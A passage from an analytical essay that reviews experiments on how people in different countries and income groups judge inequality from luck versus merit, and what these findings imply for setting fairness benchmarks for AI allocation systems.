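| India | 58 | 36 | 58 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

Americans and Chinese accepted similar amounts of inequality when it reflected merit. If an AI had to divide a bonus between a more productive worker and a less productive one, people in both countries would accept a large gap. But when a lottery had picked the winner, Americans were near the middle of the ranking, while Chinese spectators left more inequality than those of any other country. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026), which draws on the published article, reports that a large majority in China left the lucky worker with everything, while a large majority in Norway split the money equally. In the early results, Indian spectators distinguished less between luck and merit than those of any other country.

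Spectators in Norway were the most likely to reduce gaps that came from luck, but those in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi were the most likely to reduce gaps that came from performance. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden describes Norway as meritocratic rather than egalitarian and cites Norwegians' admiration for highly paid athletes as an example.

Rutar reports that across all 60 countries, 37 percent of people are meritocrats, 37 percent libertarians and 27 percent egalitarians (figures are rounded). The largest shares of meritocrats are in Canada (70 percent), Australia (68) and Italy (65). The largest shares of libertarians are in China (71 percent), Vietnam (64) and Uganda (63). The share of egalitarians varies less. Individualism predicts these differences fairly well. The most individualist country would have a share of meritocrats about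 40 percentage points higher than the most collectivist country, and a share of libertarians about 30 points lower.

### How the researchers counted meritocrats

Each spectator in the 60-country study made only one choice, so the researchers could not tell whether any particular person was a meritocrat. They worked out the shares by comparing separate groups. Suppose that in some country, 40 percent of the people told that a lottery caused the gap leave a gap, and 75 percent of those told that performance caused it do. The 40 percent who accept a gap from luck count as libertarians, and the 25 percent who remove a gap from performance count as egalitarians. The remaining 35 percent, which is the difference between 75 and 40, count as meritocrats.

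Gallup assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike apart from chance differences. With about 330 people in each group, chance can move a country's share of meritocrats by up to about 8 points in either direction. Canada and Italy may therefore not really differ, but Canada and China clearly do.

The method also assumes that nobody would accept a gap caused by luck but remove one caused by performance. Someone might do so if she sees a lottery win as God's choice but thinks that two people who both worked should both get paid. If 5 percent of people think like this, the method overstates the shares of libertarians and egalitarians by 5 points each and understates the share of meritocrats by 5 points.

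Confusion could cause larger errors. A person who picks one of the three options at random leaves a gap two times out of three, whatever caused it. A group of such people would look like two thirds libertarians and one third egalitarians, with no meritocrats. Suppose 30 percent of a country's spectators choose at random and everyone else is a meritocrat. The results would show 70 percent meritocrats, 20 percent libertarians and 10 percent egalitarians. If people in poorer countries more often found the task confusing, this could partly explain why they seem less meritocratic. It can't explain the result for China, where a large majority left the lucky worker with everything, because people choosing at random would have done that only a third of the time.

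Asking the same people about both luck and merit avoids these problems. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, did this with MBA students at an Ivy League university, and many of the students fit none of the three types. These students are very unusual, but the result suggests the types are a rough summary of how people think. The averages in the first table don't depend on the types, so they are safer to rely on.

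### Does China accept inequality from luck?

China matters most here because it has the most extreme result and about 1.4 billion people. Several studies have examined why Chinese spectators so often left the lucky worker with everything.

Some of the people the 60-country study counted as libertarians may just have been reluctant to interfere. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) compared students at elite universities in China and France and varied how the money was split at the start. The Chinese students were more likely than the French students to leave the split alone, whether it was very unequal or fairly equal. Someone who thinks inequality from luck is fair has no particular reason to protect a nearly equal split, so this looks more like a preference for leaving things as they are, though elite students may not be typical.

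In the spectator experiments, one worker already has the money, and the spectator must take some of it away to create equality. An AI allocator may instead be handing out goods that nobody has yet, such as a health programme's two glucose monitors. A person who hesitates to take 3 dollars from a lottery winner might have no objection to giving one monitor to each group of patients, so the experiments may not show how that person would want the AI to allocate them.

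Surveys also make Chinese views look less unusual. *Inequality acceptance in China*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), where three of the study's four authors work, reports that people in China consider hard work and talent much fairer reasons for inequality than luck. In this they resemble Americans more than Germans, but they support government redistribution much more than Americans do and about as much as Germans do. Another article in Science Norway reports that 20 percent of respondents in a representative Chinese survey were libertarians, meaning they thought the government should not redistribute income at all. The experiment's figure was 71 percent. The two figures are compatible, because a person can leave two strangers' pay alone and still want the state to tax the rich. But an AI developer who wanted to match "Chinese libertarianism" would get very different systems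 depending on which figure they used.

*Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice* (Lu 2024), a later experiment, found no gap between Chinese and American responses to luck. In each country, 47 percent of spectators left everything with the lucky worker. The samples may explain some of this. Lu recruited through an online panel, and 67 percent of the Chinese spectators had some college education, compared with 17 percent of China's population. The lotteries also differed. In the 60-country study, one worker's win meant that the other got nothing, but Lu determined each worker's earnings separately, so both could have won. Lu cites research showing that people accept more inequality under such rules, and perhaps this affected Americans more than Chinese.

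Adults in Shanghai also tolerated unequal rewards when the recipients were children. *Acceptance of inequality between children* (Cappelen, Falch and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 adults in Norway and Shanghai. Two children had done the same job but only one had received money, and an adult decided whether to share it between them (Urban, 2025, *Fair or Unfair?*). The Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise. Some of the children were only five, and Tungodden says that people in China accepted inequality from luck between five-year-olds almost as much as between adults, while people in Norway accepted hardly any. Because adults made the decisions, the study doesn't show what the children themselves would have considered fair.

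These studies support a real difference between China and Norway, which has appeared in two separate experiments. The evidence for a difference between China and the United States is weaker. The studies do not establish how much of the Chinese pattern reflects a view about luck and how much reflects a reluctance to overrule an existing result.

### What counts as luck

Everyone can see that a lottery winner did nothing to deserve the money, but in ordinary life luck often works through families, schools and other opportunities. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) found that spectators tolerated more inequality when luck took the form of unequal opportunities and they weren't sure how much it had influenced the result. They relied on rough rules of thumb, but less so when the researchers told them how important luck had been. A spectator who would equalise incomes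 after a lottery might therefore leave a gap if one worker had a better start.

Lu studied unequal starts that come from parents' money. The workers were students at a Chinese university, each with a parent taking part from home. In two versions of the experiment, the students earned 6 points through luck or through their own performance. In two others, a parent could earn 15 points, again through luck or performance, and give the student 6 of them. Three quarters of the parents who could give points did so. Spectators, 2,824 in the United States and 2,713 in China, then divided the points between a student who had 6 and another who had none, knowing that each decision had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. The table gives the share of spectators who left all 6 points where they were, followed by the share who split them equally.

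| Where the 6 points came from | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Student's performance | 59% and 13% | 53% and 9% |
| Student's luck | 47% and 28% | 47% and 20% |
| Parent's performance | 42% and 31% | 51% and 20% |
| Parent's luck | 34% and 41% | 47% and 19% |

American spectators accepted less inequality when a student's money came from a parent than when the student had won it by luck, though the difference was slight and barely significant if the parent had earned the points by performing well. When the parent had also been lucky, more Americans split the points equally than left them as they were. Chinese spectators treated the two kinds of parental money the same, and there was only weak evidence that they accepted less inequality from parental money than from money the students had earned themselves.

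To test whether Americans objected to the parents' decision to give, Lu also ran two versions in which the researchers transferred the 6 points automatically. The results were about the same. Americans disliked that one student had a parent with money to give and the other didn't, whether or not the parent chose to give it.

*Fair Like Us?* lists dividing estates as an allocation problem, and an AI system that helped with it would have to deal with this difference. A benchmark based on Americans' choices in lottery experiments would allow more inherited advantage than Americans themselves accept. In China, questions about lotteries and questions about inheritance would lead to similar settings.

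People also disagree about what "luck" means. Tungodden notes that some cultures have no such concept, because they believe everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes this may have thought that the worker who won the lottery was meant to receive the money. The researchers could give everyone the same explanation of the lottery, but they couldn't ensure that everyone believed the same thing about why that worker won. This may not matter for an AI allocator, since the public would also interpret real cases through those beliefs. It matters more for the claim that Chinese and Norwegian people hold opposite principles, since the two groups may partly be judging different situations.

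### Other countries and younger people

Evidence from Mozambique and Vietnam supports the general finding about merit but conflicts with the 60-country study on Vietnam. Ferreira, Gisselquist and Tarp (2025), in *Is inequality always unfair?*, had pairs of participants do a task, then gave one of them more money because of luck or performance. Both participants proposed how to divide the money. In both countries, people accepted more inequality when it came from performance. The Mozambican sample had more libertarians than egalitarians, while the Vietnamese sample had fewer. In the 60-country study, by contrast, 64 percent of people in Vietnam were libertarians, the second-highest share of any country studied.

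One likely reason is that Ferreira and colleagues' participants were stakeholders, so the person with less money could gain from an equal split and the person with more from no change. The samples also differed. In a survey alongside the experiment, about 55 percent of the Vietnamese participants agreed that it is fair for luck to determine a person's income, while close to 90 percent said this of hard work and of talent. In Mozambique, more than 60 percent considered each of the three fair. Most of the Vietnamese participants therefore accepted luck in principle but ranked it below merit, a distinction that is lost when people are sorted into three types.

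In a second round, the participant with less money could suggest a division before the other made the final decision. People still accepted more inequality when the gap came from a difference in performance, and communication did not change how much this mattered. Whether the participant with more money followed the suggestion depended on the country and on the source of the gap. Communication therefore did not bring the two countries to a common standard, though one suggestion is a very limited form of discussion.

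Ferreira and colleagues also mention an experiment by Jakiela in which people in Kenyan farming villages treated earned and unearned income alike, while Americans did not. So the preference for rewarding merit is very common, but it is stronger in some places than in others.

Children show a similar mixture of common and local patterns. *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets, and if she rejected it, neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that gave the other child more. Older children also tended to reject divisions that gave themselves more, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States.

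In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, envy appeared everywhere but guilt appeared in only some places. This is a reason to be careful about claims that humans are naturally averse to inequality. Wanting not to come last seems to be universal, but that is different from wanting other people to be equal to each other. Uganda was one of the three places where guilt appeared, which makes a simple contrast between Western and non-Western countries look doubtful, at least for children.

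### Six dollars and two strangers

A health ministry might reasonably doubt that people's views about a 6-dollar bonus apply to patients, because the bonus was extra money and no worker's health depended on it. People who would let one worker keep all 6 dollars might still refuse to leave one patient without treatment. The small amount is probably not the main problem, since spectators in Hufe and Weishaar's experiment chose almost the same divisions whether or not real money depended on them. There is also evidence that such choices predict people's politics. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) combined games with large surveys in the United States and five European countries, and found that people whose choices were egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian differed greatly in their support for taxes and transfers.

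The three options probably distort the averages somewhat. A spectator who thought a split of 5 and 1 was fair had to choose more or less equality than she wanted, and nobody could give the unlucky worker more than half. In the earlier American and Norwegian study, people could move any amount, and Americans again accepted more inequality than Norwegians.

A more serious limit is that nearly all the spectators were deciding about strangers, many of them in another country. The researchers used the same pool of workers everywhere to keep the task identical. But *Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022) found large differences, both within and between countries, in how far people's moral views distinguish between those close to them and everyone else. Where people feel strong duties to relatives and neighbours and weak duties to outsiders, spectators might leave unequal pay between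 two online workers unchanged and still share generously with people close to them. They would look libertarian in the experiment, and a national health system that copied the result would be applying a rule for outsiders to its own citizens.

The answers also predate the COVID-19 pandemic. The fieldwork ran from July 2018 to March 2019, according to Almås and colleagues' (2019) registration of the study. Nobody has repeated the whole experiment, so it is hard to know how quickly national averages change.

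### Do institutions shape views, or the reverse?

Almås and colleagues found that people in more unequal countries chose more inequality in the experiment, and they saw the same pattern when they compared regions. People who tolerate inequality may elect governments that do little about it, or living in an unequal country may teach people to tolerate it. Science Norway reports that the researchers can't tell which comes first.

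Whether people's views produced their institutions or the institutions produced the views affects the case for national benchmarks. If the views came first, an allocator that matches them would respect something people chose. If the institutions came first, it would help preserve arrangements that people may never have had the chance to reject. Adapted preferences raise the same problem for individuals.

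Evidence on whether these views change over time is mixed. *Are Fairness Perceptions Shaped by Income Inequality?* (2022) looked at 18 Latin American countries in the 2000s, when inequality fell in most of the region. In 17 of them, the share of people who considered the distribution of income unfair moved in the same direction as the Gini coefficient. People objected more when inequality was higher, so they hadn't simply become used to it. But they were judging their own country at the time, whereas the spectators were applying a principle to two workers, and a principle can stay the same while the country changes. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden offer what they call tentative evidence that experience of democracy makes people's morality more universal, so institutions seem able to influence related views. Neither study shows how much of the difference between China and Norway comes from institutions.

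Beliefs about what causes real-world inequality also matter. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide think luck produces more inequality than merit does. In their early results, people in rich countries put more weight on background and less on choice than people in poor countries did. In most countries, people considered their own country's inequality unfair and largely supported more redistribution, with the United States as the most striking exception. So a Chinese citizen can accept a lottery winner's 6 dollars and still think the rich people in her country are too rich.

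Two people who share a principle can also want opposite policies if they disagree about who has earned what. Folkestad (2026), in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*, reports an argument by Cappelen and Tungodden that meritocrats often disagree about redistribution for this reason. Harrs and Sterba found that a belief in merit predicted support for policies strongly among meritocrats and less strongly among everyone else. An allocator that used the same meritocratic rule in two countries could therefore give different answers if it also copied local beliefs about who had earned what.

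### One world, sixty countries or eight billion people

People within a country disagree so much that even a perfect national benchmark would leave many of them unrepresented. Even in China and Canada, where Rutar lists the largest majorities for a single view, about three in ten people hold another view.

By a rough calculation, nationality accounts for a sixth of the variation in who is a meritocrat when two countries differ by the 40 points mentioned above. If 20 percent of people are meritocrats in a very collectivist country and 60 percent are in a very individualist one, then 40 percent are meritocrats in a group with equal numbers from each. The total variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Each country differs from the average by 20 points, so the variance between countries is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, which is a sixth of the total. Disagreement between people from the same country accounts for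 the rest. Nationality would explain even less for two countries closer to the middle.

Other personal details help very little in predicting what someone considers fair. In the early results, women chose a Gini about 0.013 lower than men, people in cities chose one about 0.011 lower than people elsewhere, and differences by education were smaller still. By comparison, telling spectators that performance rather than luck had caused the gap changed the Gini they chose by 0.26. Knowing that a user is a 40-year-old woman in a large city would hardly improve a developer's guess about her views, and asking her would work much better.

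These facts weaken the case for national benchmarks, but differences between countries can still reverse a majority, even though they are a small share of the variation. Suppose everyone in the 60-country study voted on whether to equalise gaps due to luck, and then on whether to equalise gaps due to performance. Meritocrats and egalitarians, nearly two thirds of people, would vote to equalise gaps due to luck. Meritocrats and libertarians, nearly three quarters, would vote to allow gaps due to performance. The meritocratic position would therefore win both votes, though only 37 percent of people are meritocrats. It would win both easily in Canada but lose the vote on luck in China, Vietnam and Uganda. It would also lose that vote in India, since AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance.

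The worldwide result about luck also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. China and India supplied about a tenth of the respondents but have more than two fifths of the people in the 60 countries. If the global figure counts all respondents equally, giving these two countries their population share would raise the proportion who accept a gap from luck from 37 percent to about 46 percent. This calculation uses 71 percent for China, a cautious 50 percent for India and 34 percent for everyone else. Weighting the other countries by population as well would probably raise the figure further, because Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria all ranked among the twelve countries most tolerant of gaps from luck. It is therefore unclear whether most people in the 60 countries would accept such a gap.

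A single default is therefore much easier to defend for some decisions than for others. If an AI divides bonuses between workers whose performance it can measure, most people in most countries would accept a gap, though they might argue about its size. If it divides glucose monitors between patients whose bodies respond differently, the difference is due to luck, and national majorities disagree most about inequalities due to luck. Before using a worldwide setting for such decisions, a developer would need to ask people in China and India how they would divide monitors that nobody owns yet, because their refusal to take money from a lottery winner doesn't show how they would do this.

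## Differences between rich and poor, and what impartial roles change

Income might explain some of the disagreement that nationality doesn't, since redistribution benefits poor people and costs rich people money. If rich and poor people disagree only out of self-interest, whoever sets an AI allocator's benchmark could reasonably discount the disagreement. But if they have different views of fairness, discounting one side would mean overruling its view of what is fair.

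Harrs and Sterba use a simple model to separate these two possibilities. Everyone pays the same share of their income in tax, and the government divides the revenue equally. A voter whose income is y, in a society where the average is ȳ, prefers this tax rate:

preferred rate = m + (ȳ − y) / γ

Here m is the rate she considers fair, and γ (gamma) is the weight she gives to fairness. The second term is her self-interest, which raises the rate if she earns less than average and lowers it if she earns more.

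Suppose the average income is 1, Nadia earns 0.5 and Tom earns 1.5. If both consider a 30 percent tax rate fair and both have a γ of 5, Nadia prefers a rate of 40 percent and Tom prefers 20 percent. They would also prefer these rates if Nadia considered 40 percent fair, Tom considered 20 percent fair, and neither cared about their own income. Without self-interest, both would choose 30 percent in the first case, but their answers wouldn't change in the second. A survey about taxes can't distinguish these cases, so the most useful studies ask rich and poor people to divide other people's money.

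### Future executives as spectators

Preuss and colleagues studied 271 MBA students at Cornell University, many of whom will probably become senior managers. They ran the experiment at the end of mandatory classes so that it would not mainly attract students with a special interest in fairness. Each student divided 6 dollars between two workers in all three situations that Almås and colleagues used: luck (here a coin flip), merit, and luck with half of any transfer lost.

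The researchers compared the students with four representative samples of Americans. One came from *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023) and another from Harrs and Sterba. The table gives the average Gini coefficient each group chose.

| Group | Luck | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell MBA students | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cornell business undergraduates | 0.42 | 0.73 |
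| Public, Almås and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Public, Cohn and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Public, Harrs and Sterba | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Public, earlier survey by Preuss and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| The four public samples pooled | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The MBA figures include an adjustment for the students' backgrounds. Without it, the figure for merit is 0.62.

Compared with the pooled public, the MBA students accepted much more inequality from luck and slightly more from merit. But the four public samples differ from each other by more than the students differ from the pooled average. The students left twice as much inequality from luck as Harrs and Sterba's respondents, yet slightly less than the respondents in the researchers' own earlier survey. The difference between the students and the sample from Almås and colleagues' study, which had the most similar design, could easily be chance.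 So these students probably tolerate inequality from luck more than most Americans do, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The groups differed more clearly in how they responded to the cost of redistribution. When half of any transfer was lost, the average Gini rose by 0.21 among the MBA students and 0.20 among the undergraduates, but by only 0.01 among the American public in Almås and colleagues' study.

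The MBA students seem to have taken about as much from winners when redistribution had a cost as when it didn't, and let the losers bear the waste. The rise in their Gini therefore doesn't show that they refused to redistribute once it became wasteful. Suppose a student takes 3 dollars from the winner in both cases. Without a cost, both workers end up with 3 dollars and the Gini is 0. With a cost, the winner has 3 dollars, the loser has 1.50, and the Gini is 0.33. If all the MBA students had ignored the cost in this way, their average Gini would have risen from 0.43 to between 0.62 and 0.67. It actually rose to 0.64. The public took more from winners to make up for what was lost.

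Only 23 percent of the students were meritocrats, 23 percent were libertarians and 10 percent were egalitarians. The remaining 44 percent fit none of these three usual types, compared with about 19 percent of the public. Across their three decisions, many of these remaining students redistributed more after a coin flip than after a difference in performance, but still let the lucky worker keep extra. For example, a student might move 2 dollars after a coin flip and 1 dollar after a difference in performance. About a fifth of all the students followed this pattern. The students who did so spent as long on their decisions as other students and passed an attention check at the same rate, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

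None of the students could gain from these choices, so direct self-interest is also an unlikely explanation. But the experiment can't show where their views came from. People who care about efficiency may choose business school, or they may learn to care about it there. The similar results for undergraduates suggest that an MBA course alone is not responsible.

### Wealth and how people got it

Having a high income seems to matter less than being a future executive. Preuss and colleagues pooled the better-off people in the four public samples, mostly those with household incomes above $100,000. This group chose an average Gini of 0.28 for luck and 0.54 for merit, almost the same as the public as a whole. In Almås and colleagues' data, though, better-off Americans chose a Gini 0.17 higher when redistribution had a cost, nearly as large an increase as among the MBA students. Better-off Americans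 may therefore agree with everyone else about what is fair but be less willing to give up some of other people's money to achieve it.

Differences in fairness views are clearer at the very top. Cohn and colleagues studied households in the richest 5 percent by income or wealth, which meant an annual income above $250,000 or at least $1 million in liquid assets. When luck determined earnings, these people chose a Gini of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the public in the same study. About 25 percent of them were libertarians, compared with 13 percent of the public, and 9 percent were egalitarians, compared with 17 percent. The share of meritocrats was about 60 percent in both groups.

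*Wealthy Americans and redistribution* also reports that people who said they had moved up into wealth were especially accepting of inequality, while those born into it had views similar to the general public's. Self-interest can't easily explain the difference, because both groups have wealth to protect. People who have become rich may conclude that others could do the same, or people who already accept inequality may work harder to get rich.

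Earlier research on elites gave participants a personal stake. Researchers writing in Slate (2015) described asking hundreds of Americans to divide real money between themselves and a stranger, while varying how much the stranger received for each dollar a participant gave up. They concluded that the American government's reluctance to pursue equality reflects the preferences of elites in both parties. Preuss and colleagues object that when people's own money is involved, researchers need strong mathematical assumptions to separate selfishness from views about fairness. They also cite other researchers' failed attempt to replicate a 2015 study of this kind with Yale law students. The spectator studies are better evidence for an allocator's benchmark.

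### The poorest and richest fifths

If self-interest explains most of the disagreement between rich and poor people, the two groups should choose alike when they have nothing to gain. *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution* (Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino, 2025) tested this with 1,200 Americans from the poorest fifth of the income distribution (household incomes below $30,000) and 1,146 from the richest fifth (above $150,000).

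Each participant decided how much of an entrepreneur's $50 to give to a person who had received $1 in the experiment. The entrepreneur earned more than $100,000 a year, and the other person earned less than $10,000. Participants made this decision 16 times, with different information about the two people each time, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision with real people.

Poor participants moved 49.1 percent of the money on average, and rich participants moved 48.8 percent. The standard deviation within each group was about 30 points, so being rich or poor barely predicted how much someone would move. Poor participants were slightly more likely to move everything (12 percent of choices against 9 percent) and to move nothing (9 percent against 8 percent).

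Information about merit influenced rich and poor participants about equally, although the researchers had expected it to influence the rich more. If the poor person worked less than 6 hours a day rather than more than 10, participants moved 3.0 percentage points less. If the entrepreneur worked more than 10 hours rather than less than 6, participants moved 1.8 points less. Whether the entrepreneur had founded or inherited the business changed the amount by only half a point. Large donations to charity made poor participants about 3 points less willing to take the entrepreneur's money but had no effect on rich participants.

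The samples could have hidden a difference, because rich participants were more liberal than rich Americans in general and poor participants were less liberal than poor Americans. The researchers adjusted for politics and report that reweighting the samples to match the population did not change their main results. The richest fifth is a much broader group than the richest 5 percent or a class of future executives, so this experiment doesn't contradict the others. Together they suggest that most well-off people are about as egalitarian as poor people when they divide strangers' money, but that some groups at the top are less egalitarian.

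In Layard and Oparina's British survey, the poorest respondents were slightly less averse to inequality than the richest. An allocator that took its benchmark from spectators would therefore have no good reason to exclude either rich or poor people.

### Is fairness a luxury?

Some researchers argue that only well-off people are financially secure enough to let moral values determine their politics. In the model above, a poor voter would have a γ close to zero, so her own income would outweigh whatever she considered fair. If this is right, a poor person's support for redistribution is weak evidence about her values, and a benchmark based on political surveys would count support that comes from financial need as moral conviction.

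In *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) studied support for redistribution in Switzerland, where citizens have voted on several strongly redistributive proposals. According to Harrs and Sterba's summary, people who were altruistic or averse to inequality in experimental games supported redistribution more than selfish people did, but only among those with above-median incomes.

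Harrs and Sterba reached a different conclusion with 1,975 responses from Americans. They had each person decide in both the luck and the merit situations to identify that person's type, then measured support for policies such as universal health care and higher unemployment benefits. Egalitarians supported redistribution more than libertarians by 0.84 standard deviations among people with household incomes up to $75,000 and by 0.86 among people with higher incomes. The gaps were also similar, at 1.03 and 1.05, when they compared only people below $35,000 with those above $100,000.

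These gaps are large compared with the gap between people in the lowest and highest income brackets, which was only 0.46 standard deviations. Whether someone was an egalitarian or a libertarian therefore predicted their politics better than whether they were poor or rich. The researchers found the same pattern among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium, although those surveys used hypothetical money and covered different policies.

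The American sample contained only 104 libertarians, so the true gap might differ somewhat between rich and poor people. But both gaps are far above zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor people don't vote on principle. The two studies may also have measured different things. Fehr and colleagues looked at selfishness and generosity, and a poor person may keep money in a game because she needs it. A spectator has no money to keep, so her choice is better evidence of what she considers fair.

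A benchmark should not discount poor people's support for redistribution just because they would benefit from it. Some of that support is self-interested, but much of it seems to reflect views they would also apply to strangers.

### Beliefs about who earned their money

Rich and poor people disagree much more about facts than about how to divide $50. Brunetti and colleagues asked participants whether people are rich because of things they control, such as hard work, or things they don't. About 64 percent of rich participants chose things people control, compared with 30 percent of poor participants. When asked why people are poor, 48 percent of rich participants and 27 percent of poor participants chose things people control.

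Yet the two groups moved almost the same amount of money. One likely reason is that the researchers told them how many hours each person worked, so they had less need to guess who deserved what. In a political debate about taxes, people don't get this information, so they rely on what they already believe.

Harrs and Sterba divided meritocrats into four groups by how strongly they believed that merit, rather than luck, explains success and poverty. The group that believed most in luck supported redistribution about as much as egalitarians did, while the group that believed most in merit opposed it at least as much as libertarians did. The difference between these two groups was about 1.2 standard deviations among both low earners and high earners.

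People may also believe whatever makes their own position look fair. A rich person who credits hard work and a poor person who blames bad luck both have a motive for their opinions, but they may also have drawn honest conclusions from different experiences. A survey can't separate these explanations because it can't randomly assign who succeeds.

In *Political Self-Serving Bias and Redistribution* (2016), Deffains, Espinosa and Thöni randomly gave participants an easy or a hard version of a task without telling them which. People with the easy version usually succeeded, so success was largely luck. Successful participants still tended to credit their own effort, while unsuccessful ones tended to blame circumstances. Successful participants then chose less redistribution, even when deciding for other people with no money of their own at stake.

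This is a problem for using spectators to remove self-interest. A spectator can't gain from her choice, but her own success may already have shaped her beliefs about why other people succeed. Rich spectators might therefore favour the rich without meaning to, especially when the facts are unclear. The best protection is to tell spectators as much as possible about how the people they are deciding about came to have what they have, as Brunetti and colleagues did. An allocator's designers can also get the facts from people who know more than survey respondents. Doctors, for example, are better placed to say whether a patient who responds slowly to glucose monitors could have done anything about it.

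### Choosing from behind a veil

Experimenters can also hide people's own positions from them. Harsanyi thought that a person behind a veil of ignorance would choose the highest average, whereas Rawls expected her to protect the worst-off. Starting in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested what people actually choose, and they reported the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992).

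In the experiment, students in groups of five had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before learning which income they would get. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average subject to either a floor under the lowest income or a cap on the gap between the highest and lowest. The students discussed these options and received real money according to the principle they chose.

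The groups reached agreement, and roughly three quarters of them chose the highest average with a floor. Hardly any chose Rawls's principle, and only a minority chose Harsanyi's. Most people evidently wanted to protect the worst-off up to a point and then let the total grow.

People who agree that there should be a floor can still want different divisions, depending on how high they set it. In the example of the two glucose monitors, the possible outcomes for the slow and quick responders are 1 and 12, 3 and 8, or 5 and 4. With a floor of 1, the division with the highest total is 1 and 12. With a floor of 3, it is 3 and 8, and with a floor of 4, only 5 and 4 is acceptable. The groups in the experiments also had to decide how high the floor should be, and they did not all choose the same level.

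Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the idea to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant belonged to a group that harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. Some members had fields full of trees, and others had fields with few. The assistant could either concentrate on the fullest fields to maximize the total harvest or help the members who were worst off. Some participants chose between these two principles before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

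People behind a veil of ignorance tended to prefer helping the worst-off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this preference. They also mentioned fairness unprompted more often than participants who already knew their position. This is evidence against treating choices behind a veil as merely personal gambles, although risk matters a great deal in other studies of inequality aversion.

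The participants then learned their positions and chose again. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original choice, even when changing it would have helped them. A rule is easier to defend as legitimate if people still accept it after learning that it disadvantages them.

Weidinger and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, where almost nobody put the worst-off first, but the two studies offered different options. Weidinger and colleagues' participants had to choose between maximising the total and prioritising the worst-off. Someone who wanted a high total with a decent minimum could not choose that, and might have chosen to prioritise the worst-off as the closer option. The experiment therefore shows that many people reject pure maximisation, but not how much of the total they would give up.

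The researchers told PsyPost that they had studied AI only in a harvesting scenario and that the results might change in other applications. They also wanted to see the experiment repeated in more regions and cultures. Participants might want a stricter floor for medical treatment than for a harvest of virtual wood, because health is at stake.

Even a well-designed veil mixes concern for others with insurance for oneself. *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Participants chose taxes in some situations without knowing their own income, and in others where the taxes did not affect them. If someone wants higher taxes in the first case, the difference measures how much she wants to insure herself. An AI allocator doesn't need insurance, so the second kind of choice is a better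 benchmark for it. The veil may be more useful for getting a group to accept a rule than for measuring what its members think is fair.

### Voting after people have won or lost

In politics, people usually know whether they are winning or losing when they vote. Bono, Chanel and colleagues, in *How We Earn Money Matters*, recreated this situation in 2008 in the regional council chamber in Marseille. Their 202 participants could earn money in four ways, and in each one success paid 10 euros more than failure.

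| Source of money | How participants earned it |
|---|---|
| Effort | Copying more symbols than the median participant in five minutes |
| Circumstances | Being born in Marseille |
| Brute luck | Having a paper that matched the colour of a ball drawn from a bag |
| Option luck | Paying 4 euros to enter a lottery and winning |

Participants then voted separately for each source on whether everyone who had succeeded should give up 2.50 euros for those who had not. They didn't know in advance how many votes there would be, which made it hard to vote strategically.

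Majorities voted to redistribute money that came from birthplace or the coloured ball and to leave alone money that came from effort or the lottery. This matches a distinction associated with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held people responsible for gambles they chose to take but not for bad luck they could not avoid. The usual contrast between luck and merit would not separate the ball from the lottery, since both were matters of chance.

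Participants disagreed a lot despite the majorities. They could combine their four votes in 16 ways, and less than a fifth of them chose the most common combination. For every source of money, winners were less likely than losers to vote for redistribution. Whether someone had won was the most consistent predictor of how they voted.

The researchers also tested whether private reflection affected how people voted. Before earning any money, 95 of the participants read about two salespeople whose bonuses depended on effort, family connections, luck or risks they had chosen to take, and judged whether each kind of bonus was fair. Of these participants, 48 percent considered bonuses from connections and luck unfair but those from effort and risk fair. Only 17 percent later voted in line with this view. Reflection had no clear effect on votes overall and did not reduce self-interest.

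Chanel, Luchini and colleagues (2025), largely the same researchers, found more reason for optimism in *Preferences for redistributive justice*. They again let people vote on money from effort, social circumstances, brute luck and option luck, and compared the votes with five theories of justice. Dworkin's distinction had the most support, though not an absolute majority. People with bad outcomes were more likely to vote in their own interest, but on average views about fairness influenced votes more than self-interest did. Participants voted for more redistribution if they knew how everyone's earnings were distributed or had encountered a petition for equality of opportunity.

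Both papers find that self-interest and fairness affect votes, and they differ mainly over which is stronger. A benchmark taken from such a vote would build some of the winners' and losers' self-interest into the allocator's decisions. Asking the same people to choose as spectators first would show how much self-interest affects their votes.

The Marseille participants were not allowed to talk to each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about discussion. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did talk, and they reached agreement, but they were also behind a veil and had to be unanimous. These experiments don't show which of the three conditions mattered most. In Mozambique and Vietnam, Ferreira and colleagues let the person with less money suggest a division, and this did not bring the two countries to a common standard. Discussion may work much better when people don't yet know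 what they stand to lose.

### If the people behind AI resemble an elite

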